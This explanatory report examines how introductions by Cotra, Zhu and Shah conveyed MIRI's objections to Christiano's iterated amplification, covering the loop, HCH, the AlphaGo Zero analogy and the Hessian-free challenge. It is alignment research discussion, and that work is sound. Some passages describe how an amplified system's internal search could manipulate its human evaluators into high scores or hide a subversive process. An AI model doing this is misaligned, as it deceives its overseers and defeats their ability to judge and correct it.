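# How Three Outside Explainers of Iterated Amplification Presented MIRI's Objections

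## Iterated amplification, MIRI's dispute with it, and the three explainers

Iterated amplification is a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for training AI systems that become much more capable than people and still try to help the people who run them. The basic idea is to let a person work with many copies of an AI, train a better AI to do what the whole group does, and repeat. Christiano developed the proposal in blog posts from about 2016 and was pursuing it at the AI company OpenAI in 2018. In May of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long critique arguing that the scheme, as he understood it, could not work. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe.

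Both men were writing for people who already knew the subject. Many others learned about the proposal, and sometimes the objections, from three sources: an introduction by Ajeya Cotra, an FAQ by Alex Zhu, and a weekly newsletter by Rohin Shah. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen still listed Cotra's post and Zhu's FAQ among the main resources, and found Christiano's own posts quite difficult. One reader of Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) wrote that it was the first time the agenda had made sense as a whole, and that the FAQ was a major reason they eventually went to work on it. People made career decisions partly because of these texts, so it matters how the texts covered the objections.

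### How the loop works

Cotra's introduction, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), starts from a trade-off in training an AI, such as a personal assistant. If developers reward the AI according to how pleased the client is, a strong learner might find methods no human assistant would have thought of. It might also earn the reward in ways the client would hate, because any reward people can write down only approximates what they want. Training the AI to copy a good human assistant is much safer because the AI stays roughly within the range of things humans do, but this also keeps it from becoming much better than a human. Christiano wants to use the safer kind of training to produce an AI far better than the best humans.

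His scheme alternates two steps. *Amplification* is the step in which a human, H, works with many copies of the current AI, A, to do better than either could alone. *Distillation* is the step in which a new, faster AI learns to reproduce what that group does. Cotra wrote the whole procedure as one line that repeats:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

It reads from the inside out. The human H works with copies of A, a new model is trained on what they produce, and that model becomes A for the next round. The *overseer* is whoever supplies the training signal, which is H alone at first and H with AI helpers later.

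Cotra's example is a personal assistant. H, who already does this job (writing emails, scheduling meetings and so on), trains a first model, A₀, to do it the same way. For illustration, Cotra assumes imitation learning much stronger than anything that existed in 2018, so that A₀ is nearly as capable as H. A₀ has no skill that H lacks, but it is fast, and H can run as many copies as the budget allows.

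In the first round, H has to organise a client's affairs. H asks one copy of A₀ to find the best time for the recurring team meeting, another to decide what to order for the client's lunch, and a third to balance the client's personal budget. H then combines their answers. H and the copies together make much better decisions than H could alone, but the group is slow and expensive to run. So a new model, A₁, learns to produce the group's output in one quick pass.

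In the second round, H works with copies of A₁. Each copy can do alone what previously took H and many copies of A₀, so H can take on a much bigger job. Cotra doesn't give the details, but the job could be planning a three-day conference. H would assign the travel to one copy, the programme to another and the accounts to a third, and spend the time making the pieces fit. A₂ then learns to do what H and the copies did together.

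A reader of the post calculated the growth, assuming that every group consists of H and two copies of the current model, that the starting model can do nothing, and that the copying is perfect. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Each round doubles the number of people whose work the model reproduces and adds one, so after n rounds the model is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is one person after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

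The one-line version confused some readers. Cotra's pseudocode starts from a randomly initialised A, which sounds useless as an assistant, but H can ignore it in the first round and do the task alone. Another reader took her remark that the group "takes over the role of H as the overseer" to mean that the procedure should overwrite H in each round. But H is the same person throughout, and only the helpers improve.

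Cotra compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that proposes moves, and a search procedure that calls the network many times to look further ahead and pick better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict what the search will pick, and the next search uses the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. Cotra points out that the analogy is limited, because the amplifying step in Go is a fixed, well-understood algorithm, whereas in Christiano's scheme it consists of whatever a human decides to do with the helpers.

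She also left Distill partly open, asking only for "narrow, robust techniques". The simplest candidate is imitation, in which the new model copies the group's output. Alternatively, the group can act as overseer and score the new model's actions. Zhu describes a mixture in which imitation mostly gets the new model started, and most of the safety comes from training it on the amplified overseer's judgments and testing it for robustness. Zhu says it is a common misconception that the scheme uses only imitation. Whether some of Yudkowsky's objections hold depends a good deal on which version is meant.

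Towards the end of her post, Cotra listed conditions the loop must meet to produce a system that is both aligned and highly capable. Distillation and amplification must each preserve alignment, and at least some human experts must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating to assistants about as clever as themselves, given unlimited time and memory. She thought these conditions were necessary but probably not sufficient. Most of the argument with MIRI is about whether they can hold.

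In 2018 there was very little evidence to settle the dispute. Christiano and Dario Amodei announced the first experiments in October, in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). They illustrated the method with the example of defending a computer network. A person who could never manage the whole job can still split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact, and can judge very small pieces, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The experiments covered only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, and used a simple algorithm in place of the human. On all five, the method roughly matched ordinary supervised learning, even though it never saw the correct answers to the full problems. The results show that the loop can run, but they leave open the two disputed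 questions of whether people can break up hard problems in this way and whether the result would be safe.

### Approval, HCH and "aligned"

Three of Christiano's terms recur throughout the argument.

An *approval-directed agent* chooses the action with the highest expected rating from its overseer, after the overseer has thought it over, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses the action whose outcome has the highest expected value. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer would think best, so with a weak overseer it will play weak chess. This is why Christiano wants the overseer to grow stronger along with the AI. The benefit he hopes for is that the agent has no reason to pursue a long-range plan its overseer would object to. Zhu compares the target to a score from 1 to 5 that people would give an action if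 they just saw the AI take it. The idea is still in use. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, David Lindner discussed a training method called MONA that rewards each step partly by how much sense humans think it makes for the long term.

*HCH* stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Christiano credits to Yudkowsky. Suppose a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had that same machine. Hugh can then pass part of a problem to a copy of himself, who can pass part of that to another copy, and so on without end. Zhu pictures an infinite tree of people in boxes. HCH is roughly what the loop would produce if distillation lost nothing and the rounds went on for ever, an A that equals Amplify(H, A). Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as an idealisation of what a person would conclude after thinking for as long as they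 liked, and arguments about the best the scheme could do tend to become arguments about HCH.

HCH has two versions. In weak HCH, the copies can only pass questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. According to Zhu, Christiano meant the strong version by this time, while most readers assumed the weak one. Zhu also warned that distilled models do not reason the way an HCH does. Despite having talked through the agenda with Christiano many times, Zhu admitted to still being confused about the sense in which an HCH would approve of the models' reasoning.

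The third term is *aligned*, whose ordinary sense is misleading here. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns A's motive, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned AI can also misunderstand instructions, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano conceded that the definition was very imprecise, since nobody knew quite what "trying" or "what H wants" means for a machine.

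He posted it on 7 April 2018, three weeks after Yudkowsky wrote his critique, and Yudkowsky seems to mean more by the word. In the critique, Yudkowsky grants that Christiano himself is "reasonably aligned" and adds almost at once that he would be more or less content to see someone hand Christiano the keys to the universe. Good intentions alone would hardly justify that much trust. This difference in meaning may explain some of the apparent disagreement about whether alignment survives the loop, but probably not most of it. Yudkowsky's arguments are mainly about how a large system could end up working against people whatever its parts intend, and that would be a failure in Christiano's sense too.

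### Who was objecting

The objections this report calls MIRI's are mainly Yudkowsky's. He set them out in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI (2018) posted on its blog on 19 May. MIRI was best known at the time for its agent foundations research, which aimed at a theoretical understanding of reasoning and decision-making that would hold for machines of any power. Christiano wanted to work with machine learning more or less as it was. So besides the technical points, they also disagreed about what safety researchers should spend their time on.

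Others connected with MIRI published their own views. Jessica Taylor had written *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* by August 2017, and noted at the top that she was not then employed at MIRI. She argued that ALBA, an earlier version of the scheme, could only align systems whose abilities come from learning rather than search or logic, that nobody had the theory needed to analyse its parts formally, and that it rested on arguments from plausibility, which give researchers little to work with. Christiano replied that he mostly accepted her account of his position. He thought learning was the most urgent and hardest part of the problem. Cotra's opening paragraph makes a point loosely similar to Taylor's, that the hope for the whole system depends on any search or logic components also being safe, but Cotra mentions no critic there.

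The views of Nate Soares, another leading MIRI researcher, appear second-hand in the 2018 exchange. A commenter on the copy of the critique posted to LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this argument took place, reported that Soares expected the first aligned general AI, if anyone built one, would probably combine ordinary machine learning with components quite unlike it. Replying in the same thread, Christiano treated Soares and Yudkowsky as both assuming that the AI in training would be vastly more intelligent than its overseer. Soares also commented on a long discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky in late 2021, well after the three explainers. These remarks don't amount to an institutional position, and MIRI may never have had one.

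Yudkowsky called his critique a "basically unedited" write-up of his views. He said that he could not pass an Ideological Turing Test for Christiano, meaning that he could not state Christiano's view well enough to be taken for one of his supporters, and that he might be attacking a "straw misunderstanding". His main complaint was that he could see no single, concrete version of the scheme that was consistent with all the answers he had heard from Christiano. In replies that Yudkowsky inserted before publishing the critique, Christiano accepted much of the account of the difficulties but rejected the account of his current beliefs. A fair summary therefore has to report both the objection and the reply, and quite often that Christiano conceded the problem and disputed only how hard it is. In notes on its later *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the research group AI Impacts recorded that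 many of his disagreements with MIRI were still "messy" and that nobody had made them precise.

### The explainers in order

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote the first of the three explainers as a guest post for Christiano's blog. It was in circulation by 5 March 2018, when the LessWrong user habryka linked to it in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (2018) and praised it as very understandable and quite compelling. It is an introduction for newcomers and covers only the motivation, the loop, one worked example and the conditions for success.

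Yudkowsky wrote his critique eleven days later, on 16 March, and named two descriptions of the approach he was criticising: "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", the title of Cotra's post. He also drew on long conversations with Christiano, so her post was not his main source. Still, the scheme's most important critic was reading it partly through an explainer, and if Cotra simplified something, he may have been objecting to the simplification.

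He published on 19 May. Shah covered the critique two days later in the seventh issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest he had started that year as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The newsletter gives a short summary of each new piece of research, followed by Shah's opinion of it. Shah reduced the critique's several thousand words to four challenges, put a sentence or so of Christiano's reply in brackets after each, and then said which challenge worried him most. Of the three explainers, only Shah's summary has the critique as its subject. It also reached readers beyond the newsletter's subscribers, because a commenter pasted it under the LessWrong copy as a numbered list and called it "nice".

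Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July, and the newsletter linked to it the next day. Zhu had been very confused about Christiano's agenda, cleared up the confusion by repeatedly asking Christiano about it, and wrote up the results as about thirty questions and answers. Zhu says the FAQ is neither an airtight defence nor an introduction, and recommends Cotra's post for the latter. Many of the questions are sceptical, including why anybody should trust a group of aligned agents to be aligned, and others about *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its operators keep control. Zhu also lists "Eliezer's thoughts", with a link, among good earlier discussions.

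The FAQ credits Yudkowsky only through that link. It does not attribute the sceptical questions, so a reader cannot tell which come from a published critique and which from a puzzled friend. Zhu presents MIRI's research as a possible source of help, suggesting that some of the open problems may need substantial progress on "MIRI-style research". A reader who skipped the links would think of MIRI as a source of useful theory and would not learn that its best-known researcher thought the scheme failed. Yudkowsky then posted another long set of objections in the comments under the FAQ, which Zhu could not have covered in advance.

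Finally, in late November 2018, Cotra's post appeared again in *Iterated Amplification*, a series Christiano curated to present the whole agenda. Zhu's FAQ became the appendix. So by the end of the year, two of the three outside explainers were part of the proposal's official presentation.

Cotra's March text could not have reported Yudkowsky's critique, which he had not yet written. The November republication could have, since it appeared six months after the critique, but it does not mention him or MIRI, so a newcomer would not have learned of the objections from either version. A reader commented that the passage about a nearly human-level first model was misleading, that Christiano had said he would probably correct it, and that both versions still had the old wording. If nobody revised a sentence that Christiano himself doubted, then probably nobody decided to leave Yudkowsky out either.

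### Four questions to ask of a summary

A summary can get an objection wrong in several separate ways, and it helps to check for them one at a time.

1. *Is the objection there?* The explainer does not have to name Yudkowsky for the answer to be yes. An anonymous question in Zhu's FAQ counts if it makes the same point.
2. *Is its mechanism there?* "Groups of aligned agents might misbehave" is a worry. It becomes an argument once it comes with an account of how the misbehaviour would arise, and a reader who has only the worry cannot tell whether a given reply answers it.
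3. *Is its strength right?* A summary has *softened* an objection if it states it more weakly than its author did, and *hardened* it if it states it more strongly. Turning "I don't see how this could work" into "it is unclear whether this works" is a small softening, and small ones add up.
4. *Is the reply fairly placed?* Christiano's replies range from flat disagreement to an admission that the problem is hard and he is working on it. Put straight after an objection in a single sentence, either kind can look like the end of the matter.

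The four questions do not apply equally to the three texts. They all apply fully to Shah, who set out to report Yudkowsky's critique. Zhu promised only to clear up confusions about Christiano's views, but did so by answering objections, and anyone who answers an objection has some duty to state it properly. Cotra's March version can be judged on little more than whether she stated the scheme's assumptions clearly enough for a reader to see where a critic might attack it.

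## Whether a group of aligned agents is itself aligned

Amplification puts many copies of an AI to work together, which raises the question of whether the group as a whole is trying to help, even if every copy is. Yudkowsky opened his critique by arguing that a system of aligned parts doesn't always behave in an aligned way, so concluding that the whole is aligned requires a further assumption. He expected Christiano to agree with this.

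### Yudkowsky's argument

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agent's good intentions affect only the things that the agent understands.
2. When many limited agents work together on a hard problem, the group can act on an understanding that no single member has.
3. So the members' good intentions don't reach those actions, and the group isn't aligned just because its members are.

He illustrates it with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room with a huge rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for arranging symbols he can't read into a Chinese answer, which he passes back. Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, the room doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks this is a mistake, because a system can understand something that none of its parts do. In his version,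 which appears in the critique that MIRI published, the man is immortal and his pieces of paper make up a Turing machine, an abstract computer that handles one symbol at a time and can run any program given enough time.

Inferring that a group is aligned because its members are is like inferring that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside doesn't. In both cases, the whole can differ from its parts, so a group can lack the good intentions its members have. Yudkowsky adds that the man by default can't express his own taste in restaurant orders, because even if he hates duck, he can't tell which symbol means duck.

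The argument works equally well whether the room really understands Chinese or only gives competent answers, because the man couldn't steer the answers in either case.

Yudkowsky then imagines moral people operating the parts of a Turing machine, and even lets them break the rules and write a different symbol when they think it right. This doesn't help, because they can't know when to break a rule if none of them can tell whether the machine is working towards something good or evil.

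This matters because people planned to build such a thing. Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano on what a big group of small aligned agents would look like in practice, before training compressed it into one model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

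The argument is pretty convincing, but it shows only that having aligned members isn't enough to make a group aligned. A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole might still be harmless, or just useless. Yudkowsky has a separate account of how it could become dangerous even if every member means well. Suppose the group is so large that its members are unknowingly carrying out a search for whatever output they would rate highest. The search tries many candidates, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and tries again. If that process is much smarter than the members, Yudkowsky expects it to find outputs that manipulate them into giving high scores, because people "are not secure systems".

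The assumption about understanding is open to some doubt. Yudkowsky offers it only as the way he usually imagines things, and good intentions sometimes help even without understanding, as when a careful clerk refuses to stamp a form she can't follow. But if every member of a group did this, the group could do only the reasoning its members can follow, which defeats the purpose of amplification. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post put this as a dilemma. If hard reasoning has to happen on a kind of virtual machine made of people, either the people recognise that it is unsafe and stop, or they carry on and risk a catastrophe.

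It is also unclear how often nobody would understand the whole plan. Another commenter, Eli, said that ordinary bureaucracies are misaligned, but only moderately. A large company does things no single employee could do, yet its executives have a fairly good idea of the whole plan and rely on middle managers for the details. Eli concluded that Yudkowsky is right about some ways of organising small agents and wrong about others, especially hierarchies where those at the top have a rough overview. The weakness of the comparison is that an executive can still understand a company's plans. The same may not be true for the hardest problems. It depends on whether people can break those problems into understandable pieces at all, which is a question about the group's ability as much as its alignment.

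### Christiano's reply

Christiano did not argue that a group is aligned because its members are, and wrote that his argument "isn't that 'a system made of aligned neurons is aligned.'" He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that select for some result and end up favouring behaviour nobody wanted. His goal is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat.

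So he replaced the premise under attack with the assumption that people can combine agents in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimisation. Yudkowsky had asked for a narrower assumption that might actually be true, and had said he didn't know which one Christiano wanted to use. If the new assumption is true, the conclusion follows almost trivially, so all the difficulty is now in whether the assumption holds.

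Still, the change is substantive. In Yudkowsky's view, the members' good intentions have to carry over to the group somehow, and they can't if nobody understands what the group is doing. Christiano instead holds that bad behaviour needs a cause. If the causes are few and recognisable, somebody could check for them without understanding everything else.

The difficulty is recognising harmful optimisation inside a process that no one person understands. Christiano addressed this in the comments with the example of a problem that people normally solve by a flash of insight. The group could imitate the flash by generating a huge number of possible solutions and testing them, but such a powerful search might find a "solution" that fools the test. He hopes the group doing the testing can be much larger than the search, and so hard to fool. Similarly, if a theory the group is using contains a hidden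 process trying to subvert the system, that process has to work out how to do it. If understanding its reasoning can be broken down into small tasks, the group can look for that reasoning.

That approach is reasonable, but it again relies on breaking a hard job into pieces that limited people can do, and Yudkowsky doubts they can break it up that way. Christiano more or less accepted this. In reply to the example of the search for approval, he agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one." He called this a disagreement about how far people can decompose thinking, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

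He also didn't think he had found all the pressures, let alone removed them. Elsewhere in the comments he listed several that worried him. People in the system might deliberately optimise for something to stay competitive, and be unable to align the optimisation they had started. Ideas that spread easily might win out over ideas that are true. And a person might, at random or in some odd situation, start pursuing a harmful goal. He said he was struggling with these but thought there were plausible approaches.

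One commenter thought that this move only passed "the alignment buck". In a tree search, whoever handles a single branch only has to do it faithfully, and their intentions hardly matter. The result depends on whether tree search was the right method and whether the ends of the branches are scored well. The commenter suspected that choosing the right method for combining small pieces of work would be as hard as the original alignment problem. This may be too pessimistic, since people can at least study the method in advance. But Christiano's reply still leaves the problem of choosing that method, and the example is apt because the best-known illustration of his scheme uses tree search.

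### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Cotra mentions AlphaGo Zero in her first paragraph and uses it to explain the core idea before introducing the personal assistant. Christiano had already made the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in October 2017. He called the program a nice proof of concept for "a promising alignment strategy".

The program learns two functions of the current board. One, p, estimates how likely the program is to end up choosing each move. The other, v, estimates who will win if the program plays both sides. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which follows possible lines of play and explores the promising ones more. The search uses p to decide which lines to explore and v to evaluate the positions they lead to.

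Suppose p gives 60% to one move and 30% to another. The search follows the first move for a while and reaches positions that v rates as probably lost, so it spends more of its steps on the second. By the end, perhaps 20% of its steps have gone to the first move and 75% to the second. Training then pushes p towards those new percentages. The next search starts from a better p, explores more promising moves, and produces better percentages again. In principle this continues until p already predicts what the search will choose.

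Yudkowsky accepts this account of how the program improves, but his objection concerns what keeps it trying to win at Go. An exact, formal definition of winning at the end of the search supplies what he calls the system's "alignment." If p picks up a strange preference for some pattern of stones, games will show that the pattern loses. Christiano's scheme has no such definition of a good answer, so the amplified human can be judged only by the human's own amplified judgment.

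To show what can go wrong, Yudkowsky invented a Go program without the outside check. It is a recurrent neural network, which feeds its internal state back into itself and so can run for more or fewer steps, and its moves get somewhat better if it runs longer. Someone amplifying it naively trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then starts the first network from there, runs it for another 200, trains on the result, and so on. They expect this to produce an ever stronger player that still tries to win, because the original was trying to win. But Yudkowsky stipulates that the network can't get arbitrarily better by running longer, and nothing outside it shows whether the new version plays better or worse, so it has only "whatever opinion it converges to".

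The example combines two worries: that the network will stop improving, and that it will drift away from trying to win. As Yudkowsky wrote it, it mainly establishes the first. He concluded that amplification works only if the thing it amplifies could become very smart in the limit. He allowed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", but understood that the real scheme would use much more limited workers with only a day each. Christiano's inserted comment also addressed the first worry. He agreed that amplification can't beat letting a human think for as long as they like, but didn't find this a strong objection, because he expects humans to converge eventually on good enough answers.

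Christiano was more forthcoming about drift elsewhere. When Christiano (2019) republished the AlphaGo Zero post, Charlie Steiner commented that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both sides play random moves, and that this stops p from losing touch with reality altogether. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for his experiments. Steiner later admitted that he had misread part of the proposal, and thought the analogy tighter once he saw that the "tree" was a tree of subtasks.

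In the original post, Christiano also conceded that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting an agent "think longer" might, if the agent was close enough to being aligned at the start. So he would not trust the analogy's amplifier, tree search, outside a board game. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that the loop can produce great ability, but hardly any evidence that an amplified system will keep good values where nobody can specify what counts as winning.

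AlexMennen (2018) used the comparison more optimistically in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. He pointed out that people usually judge a Go program only by how often it wins, which hides the difference between trying to win and being good at achieving its goal. Tree search on top of an arbitrary value function v would produce a program that is excellent at reaching certain board positions but isn't trying to win. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by comparing its values with the positions that follow and correcting the mistaken ones. Its search therefore improves both its aim and its skill, and the training that copies the search loses a little of each. AlexMennen suggested that iterated amplification should follow the same pattern, in which distillation may do some damage as long as the human overseer repairs it in the next round of amplification.

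This way of putting the hope is helpful because it doesn't require anything to be perfect. But it relies on the human to do what the rules do in Go, and the Chinese Room argument is a reason to think that a human in a large enough system couldn't do that.

### What the explainers told their readers

Cotra's version of the analogy, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, leaves out v and doesn't mention winning or losing. This simplification is sensible for explaining the loop, but it removes the one component on which Yudkowsky's objection depends. Readers who know Go might fill it in, but others would come away thinking that a model can improve indefinitely by imitating a more thoughtful version of itself, the very idea that the recurrent network example is meant to refute. Cotra also omits Christiano's remark that tree search would not preserve alignment in the real world, although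 he had published it months earlier.

She deals with the composition problem in two places, and they don't fit together very well. In the personal assistant example, she writes that each copy of the model still acts as a human assistant would in each decision, and that because of this "we can hope" the group preserves alignment. Here she infers from the parts to the whole, but only as a hope. Three sentences later she describes this as something "we assumed" and uses it to support the next round. The example makes the inference look safe because H understands team meetings, lunch orders and household budgets perfectly well, and the group doesn't know anything that H doesn't.

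Her list of required properties is much more careful. The second item requires some way of calling an aligned agent many times that "reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimization". This is nearly word for word the assumption Christiano put forward in his reply to Yudkowsky. Unless somebody revised the passage later, the narrower assumption Yudkowsky said he couldn't identify was in one of the two descriptions he named at the top of his critique. The "straw assertion" he attacked was in the same description, a few paragraphs earlier.

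Cotra therefore showed where a critic would attack, which is what an introduction could fairly do in March 2018. She also told readers that a non-profit called Ought was gathering evidence on this property and the next one, so she was not presenting it as settled. But she did not explain how good assistants could add up to a bad group, or give an example, so a newcomer could easily take the property for a formality.

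In question 1.2.1 of *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu asks why anyone who trusts the first agent should trust a group of such agents. Zhu first admits that aligned agents working together often behave in ways one could describe as non-aligned. In Zhu's example, the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group pursues that subgoal very competently, without understanding what it is for, by counting every view three times.

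This is close to Yudkowsky's mechanism. The agents who count the views mean well, but they can't apply their good intentions to the revenue because they don't know it is the goal. Zhu says that such things happen "often", whereas Yudkowsky said only that aligned parts don't always make an aligned whole. But the example is milder than the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, where nobody has the concepts to see that something is wrong. Here the operator understands both views and revenue, and anyone who looked at the accounts would spot the trick. A reader of the FAQ would probably picture a management problem that a manager could fix.

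The remedies Zhu lists address other problems. *Reliability amplification* means combining agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right almost always. In the simplest version, a majority vote, three such agents would be right about 90% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, and more agents would do better. *Security amplification* means reducing the set of inputs, such as a weirdly compelling argument, that could make the group "go insane". The agents in the YouTube example are already reliable and sane, and they do what the other group asked. Zhu doesn't claim that these methods are enough, and says that how to preserve alignment through amplification remains an open question. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views, so readers could take that as his position too.

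The strongest form of the objection appears much later, split between two passages. Asked how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket, Zhu answers that they could act as workers in a larger thinking system, "much like ants in an ant colony", with the knowledge in a shared memory. This is very nearly Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, but Zhu offers it as a way to get more ability and doesn't mention alignment. Zhu then lists as an open problem whether people can safely break down every task they care about "without effectively implementing an aligned AGI built out of human transistors". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task.) Both passages describe people acting as small parts of a larger system, but Zhu never connects them, so a reader has to notice that the answer to the rocket question is listed as an open problem a few pages later.

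In the FAQ, Zhu also treats the Go analogy more cautiously than Cotra does. Zhu warns that people who picture the scheme as working much like AlphaGo Zero are leaving out the parts of the scheme that are supposed to keep it aligned, such as inspecting the model's thinking. This is a good correction and roughly the conclusion Yudkowsky wanted, but Zhu doesn't say what AlphaGo Zero has that Christiano's scheme lacks.

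Shah had much less space. The first of his four items reports that "a collection of aligned agents interacting does not necessarily lead to aligned behavior." This is accurate and no weaker than what Yudkowsky wrote, but Yudkowsky introduced it as an obvious point on which he and Christiano presumably agreed. Shah omits what Yudkowsky went on to argue, that alignment extends only as far as understanding and that nobody in the group would understand enough. He also omits the Chinese Room, the search that manipulates its own judges, and the whole argument about Go. Without these, the item reads as a general caution about teamwork. Shah added that the second and third items worried him most, which gave subscribers little reason to go back to the first.

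Shah's version of the reply was more problematic. In brackets, he had Christiano say that the reason for optimism is more that "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned." Christiano had described removing harmful pressure as his goal, but Shah presented it as a fact about the scheme. This made the reply much stronger than the one Christiano had given, while the objection kept its original strength. Anyone who believed the reply would have thought the objection had been answered.

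At least one reader who commented under the copy of the summary pasted on LessWrong did not believe the sentence. The reader quoted it as the fundamental reason for not trusting Christiano "to not destroy the world", since even ordinary people who hire others run into conflicting incentives. Christiano asked where he had made the stronger claim, quoted his original words to show that he had been stating a goal, and listed the pressures he was still struggling with. He added that it would be defensible to argue that nothing he had written gave any real reason for optimism about those pressures, and that his finding it reassuring looked like wishful thinking.

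## Whether small steps by limited workers add up to great ability

A group of workers that stays well-meaning is useful only if it can solve hard problems. Christiano once challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck, a task that a system like Christiano's could never get past. Yudkowsky found this hard, partly because he wasn't sure he understood the system, but he gave a specific example in the critique that MIRI published.

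### The Hessian-free challenge

The workers in the example are copies of one agent. Each copy runs for at most a day in total. It starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic but is smart enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. Yudkowsky asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks, "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI".

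Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. A training method can take better steps if it uses both the slope of the error and the rate at which that slope changes. The full table of those rates, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so Hessian-free optimisation calculates only the table's effect in the directions it needs, without building the whole table.

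Yudkowsky chose the Hessian-free method as his example because he wanted an idea without an everyday metaphor. Second derivatives have one, since anyone who has been in a car knows what acceleration is. He doubts that any such comparison could explain the Hessian-free method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design, and he thinks that person would be very unlikely to invent a good comparison even if one exists. He admits that the example was slightly obsolete, since nobody used the method any more, but this doesn't affect the argument.

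The condition about the Turing machine is essential. Workers who can follow simple rules and write on paper can run any program, given enough workers and paper. That includes a program for a mind that understands calculus, so in principle a large enough group could produce the method. But the invention would then come from the program, and Yudkowsky compares the workers to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. He is asking for great ability together with understanding, because he thinks the workers' good intentions can't guide what they don't understand. Explaining only how the group gets the ability therefore doesn't answer his objection.

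He also thought the real workers would be weaker than the ones in the example. As he understood the plan, they would be less bright than an average human, and they would live for only a day because people can't supply enough examples of month-long work for an AI to imitate. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. This doubt is about basic ability, and it probably comes more from the one-day limit than from the IQ, since the people who invented those things had years to learn and could teach each other in person.

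Christiano replied that the one obvious way he saw to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He wouldn't use the Hessian-free example, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought he could do things that he found even harder, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would consider harder. So he treated the dispute as an empirical one about how far people can divide up thinking. That is reasonable, but settling an empirical disagreement requires a task on which the two sides predict different results, and they hadn't found one.

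### What one worker has to hold in mind

In the comments on the LessWrong copy, Christiano also argued that calculus is a poor example of something a group can't divide up, because people can distribute anything they can formalise. Intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time by formal rules, so a group without it mostly loses speed. One worker could handle constraint A and another constraint B, and the group could still reason about the theory that satisfies both.

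He has a point. A worker who knows a little algebra can turn x³ into 3x² by multiplying by the exponent and then lowering the exponent by one, without knowing that the answer is a slope. A large group could do a lot of calculus this way. It is much less clear that the group could *invent* calculus, since somebody has to decide that these rules are worth having. The worker is also following rules without understanding them, like the man in the Chinese Room. Christiano noticed this too, and it raises again the problem of detecting a harmful process hidden in a theory.

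Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether the claim was that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors". This was despite the ten million having about 190 years of thinking time in total. The length of each turn matters because a scientist who needs a day or two to learn what the others have found has time to add something in a week, but not in half an hour. Another commenter worried that even a week might be too short, because each scientist could spend all of it digesting the earlier work and leave without adding anything.

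Asking how long a newcomer needs to catch up, compared with how long they have, is better than asking whether thinking is divisible in general. Yudkowsky's example guarantees that the workers fail, because they need the whole day just to reach algebra. People could measure whether real problems require that much catching up.

### Two billion years for Fermat's last theorem

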